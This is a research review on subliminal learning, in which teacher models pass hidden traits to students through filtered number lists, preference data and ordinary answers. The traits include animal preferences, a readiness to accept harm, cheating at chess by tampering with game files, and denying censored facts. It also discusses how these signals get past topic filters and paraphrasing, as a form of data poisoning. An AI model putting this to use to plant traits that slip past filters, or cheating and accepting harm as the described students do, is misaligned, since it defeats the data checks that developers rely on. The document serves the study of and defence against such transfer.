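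The classifier beat guessing by 24 percentage points for students that shared the teacher's weights, and by 12 to 13 points for students with fresh random weights. Overall CKA was high for both groups, at 0.98 for the first and 0.85 to 0.92 for the second. Along the single direction that best revealed the private label in the teacher, CKA was 0.63 for the first group and 0.21 to 0.24 for the second.

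However, the students in the first group started from the teacher's trained weights, and the teacher had already learned the private label. The same kind of classifier scored 22 points above chance on the teacher itself. These students could have kept that information from the start, so the experiment is better evidence about starting weights than about a hidden signal in the outputs. The link with alignment is also inconsistent. A student with fresh weights that trained on different sentences scored 20 points above chance, though its alignment along the private direction was only 0.25.

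Zhang and Chen ran a cleaner test of whether a student can learn a hidden behaviour from a teacher's ordinary outputs. They first trained a network on both digits and clothing photographs. The teacher was a copy of this network, trained further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the original network and copied only the teacher's digit outputs on digit images. A network trained without the swapped labels never confuses trousers with sandals, so any such confusion in the student had to come from the teacher.

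A network with four hidden units passed on about 41% of the teacher's rate of confusion. Wider networks passed on less, and convolutional networks almost none. A simulated quantum circuit passed on 95%. Zhang and Chen estimated that the digit outputs reflected about 45% of the weight change behind the swap for the four-unit network, 95% for the quantum circuit, and close to none for the convolutional networks. Ordinary outputs on ordinary images can reveal very little about how a teacher's weights have changed, while extra outputs on noise reveal nearly everything.

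### Why shared initial weights didn't help ResNets

These results seem to conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that ResNet-20 students agreed with their teacher no more often when they started from its initial weights. None of these studies directly compared digit networks with ResNets, so any explanation for the conflict is an inference. Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of it.

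The ResNet teacher had probably moved much further from its initial weights. The digit teachers typically trained for five passes through an easy dataset, while the ResNet students trained for 300 passes through a harder one, and their teacher presumably trained for about as long. In the digit networks, a student learns nothing from the extra outputs if its teacher has moved too far. The ResNet experiments with mixed weights also suggest that distance matters, since a student matched its teacher almost perfectly only when its initial weights already contained a substantial share of the teacher's final ones. The teacher's initial weights were probably too far from its final ones for the one-step argument to apply.

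The experiments also tested students on different outputs. A digit student is tested on class outputs that were never trained, so without a compatible class layer it can only guess. Stanton and colleagues tested the ResNet student on the same outputs it was trained on, its teacher's class probabilities for real images. It could therefore learn a suitable class layer from the teacher's labels instead of inheriting one, which would explain why a random start did just as well. A shared start might still have influenced which of the teacher's mistakes the student copied, but any effect was too small to show up in the agreement between student and teacher.

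Researchers could test both parts of this explanation by stopping a ResNet teacher at several points in its training and distilling each version into students that share the teacher's initial weights and students with different random ones. If distance matters, shared weights should help most with the earliest teachers. If the choice of outputs matters too, the advantage should be much larger for students trained only on extra outputs than for students trained on class probabilities.

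## Hidden teacher signal in language models

Researchers looking for a hidden signal in a language model need text whose visible content is unrelated to the trait they are testing. Cloud and colleagues used lists of numbers.

### The number-sequence experiment

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeat the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available chat model with 7 billion parameters. It has four steps:

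1. The teacher is this model with an added system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation. The prompt tells it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher receives short lists of numbers and continues them.
3. A filter discards every answer that isn't a plain list. A second language model then discards any list with a conceivable link to cats, such as a 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99, 97, 116, which are the character codes for "cat".
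4. The student is the original model without the cat prompt. It trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists, then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

In this standard example of subliminal learning, the untrained model named cats in 2.0% of its answers. Students did so in 67.7% on average across six runs, although the runs varied widely.

If the lists contained a readable hint about cats, other models should pick it up too. Blank and colleagues trained four other sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same lists, and their rates of naming cats changed by −3.7 to +0.7 points. They also trained students across two model families, Qwen and OLMo, in both directions, and none of the three animal preferences they tested rose by more than 1.3 points. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that Cloud and colleagues had put hundreds or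 thousands of lists into a model's prompt, and the model still could not identify the animal. So the lists contain the information, but apparently only training a closely related model on them reveals it.

### Entangled tokens

An early explanation came from Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A language model scores each possible next token $i$ as $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's final internal activation and $u_i$ is a fixed vector for that token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but $h$ has only a few thousand entries, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Moving $h$ a small distance $\epsilon$ along the vector for "owl" changes the score of "087" by

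$$\epsilon\; u_{087} \cdot u_{\text{owl}}$$

If that product is positive, the two tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. On this account, a teacher biased towards owls writes "087" slightly too often. The student learns to do the same, which also makes it more likely to write "owl".

Zur and colleagues first tested this without any training. They told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, and its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods succeeded or failed on many of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the lists written by the teacher with a preference for that animal. When the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below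 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens seem to carry only part of the signal.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues counts against entanglement as the main cause. When they shuffled the numbers within and across the teacher's answers, transmission fell drastically, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *It's Owl in the Numbers*. Shuffling leaves the frequency of every number unchanged, so the shuffled lists should have worked just as well if an excess of certain numbers were enough for transmission.

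Blank and colleagues report that the effect persisted when Schrodi and colleagues (2026) removed the entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that a student that has learned to prefer cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal. A general boost to the token "cat" should have made that answer more likely too.

Most experiments use teachers that like the animal, so a student that mentions owls more often might have acquired only the concept of owls and not the preference, a possibility raised in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The answers about least favourite animals suggest that at least the cat students acquired something closer to a preference.

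### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to particular positions in the lists, called divergence tokens, where two teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens given the same preceding text. After "412, 533," for instance, a cat-loving teacher might write 654 where an owl-loving one would write 645. Such positions are rare, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that leaving them out of the training loss mostly removes the transfer.

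At positions without a divergence token, the control teacher would have written the same token, so those tokens don't help identify the student's teacher. A divergence token rules out some of the alternatives. If there are 55 possible animals and each divergence token is compatible with half of the wrong ones, six such tokens leave fewer than one wrong animal on average.

The signal doesn't require random sampling. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the preference for cats passed to the student most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. Such a teacher never writes a token that has become slightly more probable but is still not the most likely, so leakage of small probabilities can't explain that result. For eagles, more random sampling worked better. Nief and colleagues also found that the strength of transfer depended more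 on which lists the teacher wrote than on randomness in the student's training, as one would expect if a few positions matter most.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but they don't explain why learning to write 654 instead of 645 would make a student favour cats.

### A steering vector learned from its side effects

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, which shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They measured the average effect of the cat prompt on the activations $h$, over number prompts $x$:

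$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{cat prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

The corresponding $v_{\text{student}}$ is the average change in activations caused by training, measured with the neutral prompt both before and after. During training, $v_{\text{student}}$ became steadily more aligned with $v_{\text{teacher}}$. For students trained on an ordinary teacher's lists, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed near 0.1.

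They then tested whether these vectors cause the effect:

- They removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, leaving the cat prompt in place. Students trained on those lists acquired almost none of the preference.
- They dropped the cat prompt and added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the teacher's activations instead. Its students did acquire the preference.
- They added $v_{\text{student}}$ to an untrained model, which then named cats much more often.
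- In trained students, they reset the activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to their original values. This removed more than half of the preference.

A vector that represents cats can pass from teacher to student through number data, because adding it to the activations also changes the scores of number tokens. These changes have nothing to do with cats and depend on the particular model. A student that learns to reproduce them can end up with the vector, and therefore with its effect on questions about animals.

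A small example shows how this works and why the student needs to be the same model as the teacher. Suppose the activations have two entries, and the teacher's prompt adds $v = (1, 1)$. The score of one number token is the first entry plus 0.2 times the second, so it rises by 1.2. The score of "cat" is the second entry, so it rises by 1. A student trained to reproduce only the change in the number's score, using a vector that starts at zero, learns the projection of $v$ onto $(1, 0.2)$, just as in the linear case. This is $(1.15, 0.23)$, which raises the score of "cat" by 0.23. If the student also trains on a second number token whose score depends on the two entries in a different proportion, it recovers all of $v$. Now suppose the student is a different model, in which the first number's score is the first entry minus 0.2 times the second. Training it to produce the same rise of 1.2 gives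 $(1.15, -0.23)$, which makes "cat" less likely.

The account predicts that a preference for an animal will pass to the student only if the animal's vector can steer the model. Blank and colleagues measured steering and transfer for 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.752 between them. Steering and subliminal learning both failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Steering worked well for peacocks, and the preference transferred after ten passes through the data, though not after two.

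More complicated behaviour can pass in the same way. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students trained to match its probabilities on number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of control teachers, which had either no steering or random vectors of the same strength, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

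#### The optimiser

The choice of optimiser, which is part of the student's prior, may determine whether the student learns the vector. Blank and colleagues found that Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, produced subliminal learning, while plain gradient descent did not. The difference remained when they adjusted the learning rates so that both fitted the number lists about equally well. Two students with nearly the same loss on the distillation set therefore behaved differently on questions about animals.

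They traced the failure to a small share of the trainable weights, whose very large gradients dominate plain gradient descent and mask the weak signal along $v_{\text{teacher}}$. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step size, the student acquired the preference.

Nief and colleagues, by contrast, report that plain gradient descent transferred preferences in the same model about as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result using those settings, so the matter is unresolved. In small digit classifiers, even a single step of plain gradient descent can move the student towards its teacher.

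### How much a single vector explains

The teacher's vector accounts for only part of the prompt's effect. When Blank and colleagues added it to the untrained model at a single position, the model's predictions of the cat teacher's lists improved about 32% as much as they did with the full prompt.

Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea more directly. They froze the student, added a vector at one layer, and trained only that vector on number lists. This transferred the preference even better than ordinary fine-tuning when the lists came from a steered teacher, but when they came from a prompted teacher, only ordinary fine-tuning transferred it reliably. They conclude that the data carries traces of both the trait and how the teacher acquired it.

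This conflicts with the single-vector account, at least for prompted teachers, but the two sets of experiments differ. Hadley and Gultepe used other models (Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B) and added their vector at one layer, while Blank and colleagues, in several tests, added theirs at every layer, which is a much larger intervention. A prompt affects every layer, so a student may need changes at several layers to imitate it.

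Hadley and Gultepe also argue that the link between a trait and the numbers is essentially random. They added noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student, which made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. If the numbers reflected learned associations with the animal, noise should have weakened transfer. They infer that similar prompts, such as one about tigers and one about lions, need not produce similar lists.

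Evidence on colours fits poorly with that inference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B teachers favourite colours, 30 in all, and measured how each one changed students' preferences for the others. Similar colours formed clusters, and students' preference for a related colour sometimes rose more than their preference for the teacher's own. A steering vector would explain this. Similar colours have similar vectors, so a student that recovers the teacher's vector only roughly may end up closer to the vector for a neighbouring colour. The side effects on numbers can be arbitrary, as the noise experiment suggests, and still be similar for similar vectors.

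#### Skills that a vector reproduces only in part

Dubiński and colleagues looked for traits too complicated for a single vector to represent. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a task that could not have appeared in any language model's earlier training. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then continued word lists and answered everyday requests, and the researchers removed digits and any words related to the task from its output. They trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for the filtered text.

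The other task was counting letters in a string of words. Training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the same requests, but with answers from the original model, scored 26.6%. A student from a different model family gained nothing from the teacher's answers, although it could learn the task from direct examples. When LoRA was restricted to the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%.

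The best students were compared with a steering vector trained directly on each task. For the random network, the scores below are the share of output variation that the predictions explain. Always guessing the average would score 0, and the teacher scored 0.92 on familiar inputs.

| Test | Student | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, familiar inputs | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random network, inputs shifted by 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
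| Random network, inputs written as words | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 59.8% | 48.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The vector did well on the kind of input it was trained on, but the student generalised better. The vector had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on correct answers to the task, while the student never saw the task. The comparison doesn't rule out a combination of several vectors, because the researchers added theirs at only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt.

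The form of the teacher's output also mattered. A student trained on text sampled from the teacher, instead of on the teacher's probabilities, always answered the random-network task in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. It might have done better with enough text, since sampled text carries the same information with more noise.

### Dependence on the prompt

Subliminal learning can disappear when small details of the input change. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on number lists from a teacher with a preference for wolves. They trained each student with one of three system prompts: the model's default ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud..."), an equivalent naming ChatGPT, or an empty prompt. They then tested each student with all three. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. The table gives the rates for students trained with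 LoRA at rank 32.

| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt and 12.9% of the time with an empty one. Even that smaller rise may have little to do with the training match, because the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same (13.0%) when tested with an empty prompt. The 12.9% may be how often this model names wolves under an empty prompt after training on number lists.

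Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't always transfer the teacher's preference to the student. With the ChatGPT prompt in both, the preference for cats never rose above 1.3% at any rank from 2 to 256. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the default prompt raised the best result for wolves to 75.8%, but cats stayed below 3%, and nobody has explained why.

Nief and colleagues switched the student's learned changes on and off at individual tokens to find where the effect arises. Most of the preference remained when the changes were active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and most of it disappeared when they were active at every other token instead. When the system prompt was empty in both training and testing, the effect depended on the formatting tokens that mark chat turns.

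So a question about animals partly resembles the distillation set, because both begin with the same system prompt. In the linear case, the teacher could affect only the part of an unseen input that lay within the data span, and the shared prompt seems to play a similar role here. The student learns to change its activations at the prompt tokens, and later tokens pick up the change through attention. This fits the steering-vector account, but the vector may be absent when the input doesn't include those prompt tokens.

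The wording of the training data also matters. Schrodi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the effect, and Hadley and Gultepe see this as a further sign that the signal has no meaning of its own. But when Blank and colleagues had a teacher with a preference for tigers reword an ordinary set of instructions and answers, students trained on its wording acquired the preference.

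### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product modifies it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ scales the change. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000.

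Nief and colleagues found that transfer rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased. The preference for cats peaked at 39.0% at rank 8, for wolves at 50.4% at rank 32, and for eagles at 71.9% at rank 128. The effect vanished under full fine-tuning, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models. But when they steered a teacher with vectors for traits such as talking like a pirate, fully fine-tuned students did acquire those traits, though less strongly than students trained with LoRA.

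Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0002, and the same amount of data, 10,000 lists, at every rank. They also set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, which means lower ranks need higher learning rates. A reply published in July 2026 varied both the learning rate and the amount of data, and discarded any student that no longer wrote coherent text. It reproduced the rise and fall at the original learning rate. With the best learning rate for each rank, low ranks transferred the preference well, so the initial rise disappeared.

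With 10,000 lists, high ranks and full fine-tuning still showed no effect at any learning rate. With 250,000 lists, the preference transferred at every rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of lists grew towards a million. Training for 40 passes through 10,000 lists transferred the preference less strongly at high ranks than two passes through 25,800. This makes sense if the signal lies in divergence tokens, because repeating a list adds no new ones.

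The claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact therefore doesn't hold as stated. Low-rank training does need far less data to produce the effect, perhaps because a small addition to the weights has little room to memorise the lists and is more likely to learn one direction that fits them all. That could matter in practice, since many developers fine-tune with LoRA on small datasets. But fine-tuning all the weights doesn't rule out the effect, especially on a large dataset. The reply did not test the dependence on the system prompt, so it leaves that part of the original paper unchallenged.

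Experiments that fail to find the effect may also have missed it. In one fully fine-tuned student from the July experiments, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start of training, but the student did not output "cat" for about a thousand steps. The sampling method never picked very unlikely words, so a test that only counted answers would have missed the change. Results for Llama 3.1 8B also differ sharply between laboratories. Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning in it, while Hadley and Gultepe, using three times as many lists and a different prompt, raised some preferences to nearly 100%.

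### Preference data and the log-linear account

A teacher can also pass on a trait by choosing text that other people or models wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from the hypothesis that a language model's log-probabilities are approximately linear. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

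Here $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn text into vectors with about 10,000 entries. The effect of a prompt such as "You really love owls" is then a single direction, $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. An example $(p, r)$ points towards owls if the owl prompt makes the response more likely:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx v \cdot \psi(p, r) > 0$$

Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, apply this to number lists. On average, a list written by the owl teacher has a higher log-probability with the owl prompt than without it, because the average difference is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the original model's, which can't be negative. Fine-tuning raises the probability of all the lists together, so it moves the student along the sum of their vectors, which points partly towards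 owls.

The signal in any one number can be tiny. Suppose the original model chooses between two numbers with equal probability, and the owl prompt changes this to 52% and 48%. The average difference in log-probability is 0.0008 per number. Over 100,000 numbers, this adds up to about 80, more than six times the typical random variation in the total. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) gives a similar account, in which a biased teacher's samples provide a small but consistent push, and the student's activations drift along the trait's direction as training continues.

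If this is right, ordinary datasets should already contain many examples that point weakly towards almost any trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, where each example has a prompt, a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. They scored each example by how much the trait's prompt widens the gap between the two:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid s, p)}{P(r^- \mid s, p)} - \log\frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}$$

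If the preferred response is twice as likely as the rejected one without the owl prompt and three times as likely with it, the score is $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The researchers removed examples with an obvious link to the trait, kept the highest-scoring ones, and trained a student on those without any system prompt. In one case, they prompted the teacher to respond in Spanish. The selected data contained no Spanish, but the student began to answer in Spanish. The same method also produced students that preferred particular animals or adopted the persona of an evil ruler.

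When the teacher only selects examples from an existing dataset, the hidden signal lies entirely in which examples it selects. A suitable control is a student trained on examples selected from the same dataset with a different prompt. In the July 2026 experiments, a preference for owls learned from selected preference data grew stronger as LoRA's rank rose, the opposite of the trend for number lists. The two tests used different models and animals, so the form of the data may not be the only reason for the difference.

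The log-linear account assumes that different models share roughly the same vectors $\psi(p, r)$, so examples that push one model towards owls should do the same to another. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that selected preference data changed students from other model families, as this predicts, but Qwen's number lists had no such effect on OLMo, or even on other sizes of Qwen. Perhaps models share the directions that correspond to meaning, which ordinary text covers well, and differ in the arbitrary ones that numbers depend on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes recent evidence that traits passed between different models when the teacher's prompts covered a broad range of subjects, which fits this explanation.

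## Dispositions that cross between model families

If different model families share many associations between words, ordinary text should be able to carry a teacher's dispositions, meaning general tendencies in its choices, from one family to another. Tang and Yen (2026) tested this in *Imprinting* by asking whether a student that copies correct answers to science questions also picks up its teacher's readiness to accept a risk of harm to people.

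### Two teachers with the same right answers

Tang and Yen made both teachers from Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. They trained them on 22 short scenarios, each with two endings, generated with the language model Claude Fable 5. One scenario begins "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed. During training, Tang and Yen pushed each teacher's internal activations towards the opposite ending, so the teacher had to learn a preference strong enough to overcome the push. A control teacher went through the same procedure with 22 neutral choices, such as whether to give distances in metres or feet.

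ManagerBench measured the disposition by having each model run an operation and choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model takes the safe option. It was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding one. None of the new teachers differed significantly from the original in general knowledge, instruction-following or refusal of harmful requests.

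The teachers then answered 16,364 questions in science, engineering and mathematics, showing their reasoning. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that the original model and all three new teachers had each answered correctly at least once. Every student trained on these same questions, with correct answers from one teacher. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B, and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B is an older model related to the teacher and tokenizes text in almost the same way, so Ministral and Granite are clearer tests of transfer between families.

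### Gaps in harm avoidance

The table shows each student's harm avoidance before distillation and after training on one teacher's answers.

| Student | Before | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.0% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.0% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The students of the two opposed teachers differed by 27.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 23.5 for Granite and about 15 for Ministral. The Ministral and Granite students became more harm-avoiding whichever teacher they copied. A before-and-after comparison would therefore have missed the harm-accepting teacher's effect on them, which appears only when they are compared with students of the other teachers.

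Tang and Yen repeated the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite runs with two more random seeds. The new gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The first run had given the largest gap for both students, so the three-run averages of 23.2 and 19.6 are better estimates.

Some of the difference may come from general caution. In some ManagerBench scenarios, only property is at risk, and the sensible choice is to pursue the goal. Granite made that choice 92.7% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, but 81.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one.

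On two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the choice of teacher had no consistent effect. The teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests, so this result doesn't show that refusal habits can't cross between families. In a test of tool use, students of the harm-accepting teacher chose an openly harmful tool somewhat more often. Among scenarios in which the student used any tool, the rates were 30.6% against 25.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 74.7% against 68.1% for Granite. Granite's result depends on how one counts the scenarios it left unfinished.

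The effect was weaker with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The two teachers differed by 26.8 points, not much less than the 31.4 points between the Qwen teachers, but the gap between their students was about 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Ministral comes from the same company as the teachers but picked up less of the disposition than Qwen2.5-7B, so a shared developer doesn't seem to help.

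### Masking and rewriting the answers

To find out what carries the disposition, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, where the two teachers' predictions differ. They left these positions, about 2% of the total, out of the training loss but kept the tokens in the student's input. As a control, they left out an equal number of other positions at random.

| Positions left out of the loss | Gap for Qwen2.5-7B | Gap for Granite-4.1-8B |
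|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random 2% | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Accuracy on new science questions did not change significantly. The result for Granite is convincing, because 9.5 points is well below the 16.7 to 23.5 points that three runs produced without masking. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is less convincing, because its unmasked runs ranged from 18.7 to 27.7 points and chance could account for some of the drop to 19.6.

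Masking may not close the whole gap, because two teachers can agree on the most likely token but give it different probabilities. The teachers sampled their answers, so these differences affect how often each word appears even after masking.

None of the forty most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher refers to harm or safety. The words on which the teachers differ most include "spread", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "outcome" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding teacher. All six also occur in the scenario endings that each teacher had learned, such as "round the risk down" and "decide on the harm alone", so the teachers apparently kept some of this vocabulary when they explained science problems. Someone who knew the scenarios might therefore notice part of the difference between the two sets of answers.

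Tang and Yen also had each of the three student models paraphrase the teachers' answers before any distillation, then trained all three students on each set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations of paraphraser and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more harm-avoiding than the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite students, the gap was 22.2 points with Qwen2.5-7B's paraphrases, 14.7 with Ministral's and 7.3 with Granite's.

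The model that paraphrased the teacher's answers also influenced the students. When Ministral did the paraphrasing, Qwen2.5-7B students became less harm-avoiding than they were before distillation, regardless of which teacher wrote the original answers.

The paraphrases were quite close to the originals. More than 90% of the words from divergence positions still appeared in Qwen2.5-7B's paraphrases. About 63% to 66% of those words were divergence tokens again, compared with 6% to 12% of words from random positions. The disposition therefore survives light rewording, but a more thorough rewrite might remove it.

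### Teacher scores and later training

The disposition can pass to a student that is never trained on the teacher's text. In an on-policy version of the experiment, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite wrote their own answers to the same questions, and a Qwen3-32B teacher only supplied probabilities for what they had written. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. The figures for Granite were 33.4% and 42.5%.

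These gaps are less than half as wide as those from training on the teachers' answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, almost all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher, since the original teacher's student scored 35.5%. Here the teacher's influence must have come through its probabilities, though it could still have visibly changed the student's own wording.

In Tang and Yen's experiments, safety training after distillation raised harm avoidance in every student, but it did not always narrow the gap between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original Qwen3-32B. The training taught students to prefer the safer response in each of 5,000 pairs. The gap fell from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Preference pairs written specifically about trade-offs between goals and safety did no better at closing it.

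Another method, fine-tuning on safety responses alone, backfired. Harm avoidance dropped below 8% in every student, and they complied with far more harmful requests.

Diluting the data before distillation worked better for Qwen2.5-7B. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, Qwen's harm avoidance was 47.4%, about the same as with the original teacher's answers alone. Granite needed three quarters of the answers replaced to reach that point.

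### Sentiment in ordinary answers

A cross-family result from November 2025 had already prompted a dispute about what such experiments show. The researchers, then at the AI safety programme LASR Labs, told Gemma 3 12B to love a particular target while giving short answers to everyday requests. The targets were Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin and Ronald Reagan. Keyword filters removed answers that mentioned the target. A second model, given the target and the method, checked each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any it flagged. Qwen and OLMo students trained on the remaining answers still came to name the target as a favourite about as readily as Gemma students did.

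Readers objected that the remaining answers contained faint associations with the target. For example, the pro-Stalin answers often used the phrase "forging ahead", and the pro-New York answers recommended public transport as a response to climate change. Models from any family could learn such links from human writing. On this view, the result is subtle generalisation from visible content, much like emergent misalignment, and requires no hidden teacher signal.

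The students' near misses support this objection. Some students trained on the Stalin data came to favour Lenin, and stricter filtering of the Catholicism data produced a preference for Eastern Orthodoxy. One reader also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a description of the method and 1,000 answers from each set, leaving out the most obvious ones. It identified three of the five targets, but only one of those three when it wasn't told about subliminal learning.

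Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, argue that the result is more mysterious than this. The preference survived their strictest filter, so they say it can't come only from answers with a recognisable link to the target. It also survived when another model paraphrased every answer, so it doesn't depend only on exact wording. When they used a steering vector to make the teacher favour Catholicism, its answers transferred the preference less well, even though some were openly about Catholicism.

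The filter was less thorough than this defence assumes. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) searched the Catholicism data for words such as "grace", "reverence" and "discernment", which suggest the religion without naming it. About one answer in 200 contained such a word. Given the same instructions, a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of a sample of these answers, compared with 2% of the others.

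Feng and colleagues then generated new data from the same teacher and filtered it with Gemini. Gemma students trained on it at LoRA rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often as before. This was a single run, but it suggests that readable cues account for much of the effect. The paraphrasing test is consistent with this, because a paraphrase that keeps an answer's content also keeps its associations.

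A staged filtering test could separate the explanations. At each stage, readers who haven't been told the teacher's preference would try to guess it from the teacher's answers, and researchers would remove the answers that helped the readers most. The researchers would then train two students on the remaining answers, one from the teacher's own base model and one from another family. If readable associations explain everything, both students should lose the preference by the time readers can guess no better than chance. If the data also carry a signal specific to the teacher's model, the student from that model should keep some of the preference after the other has lost it. If both students keep the preference when readers can no longer guess it, the data must contain associations that different models share but readers can't detect.

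### Traits that survive topic filters

Filtering by topic can also fail when nobody has planted a trait. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, had teachers answer about 20,000 general prompts and trained students from other model families on the answers. One teacher, Gemma 3 27B, tends to express distress when a user keeps telling it that it's wrong. A Qwen student picked up a milder form of this tendency, even after a filter had removed every answer with any detectable negative emotion. The Qwen student showed more distress than a student of a Llama teacher, so distillation in general was not the cause.

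Conmy also checked whether the student was imitating Gemma's reputation because it identified as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it still expressed just as much distress.

In another case, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors. A Llama student trained on its answers denied about 35% of such facts, compared with about 1% before training. Conmy had removed the only 4 of the 20,000 answers that touched on sensitive Chinese topics, so the student may have learned the habit from answers on politics in general. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%.

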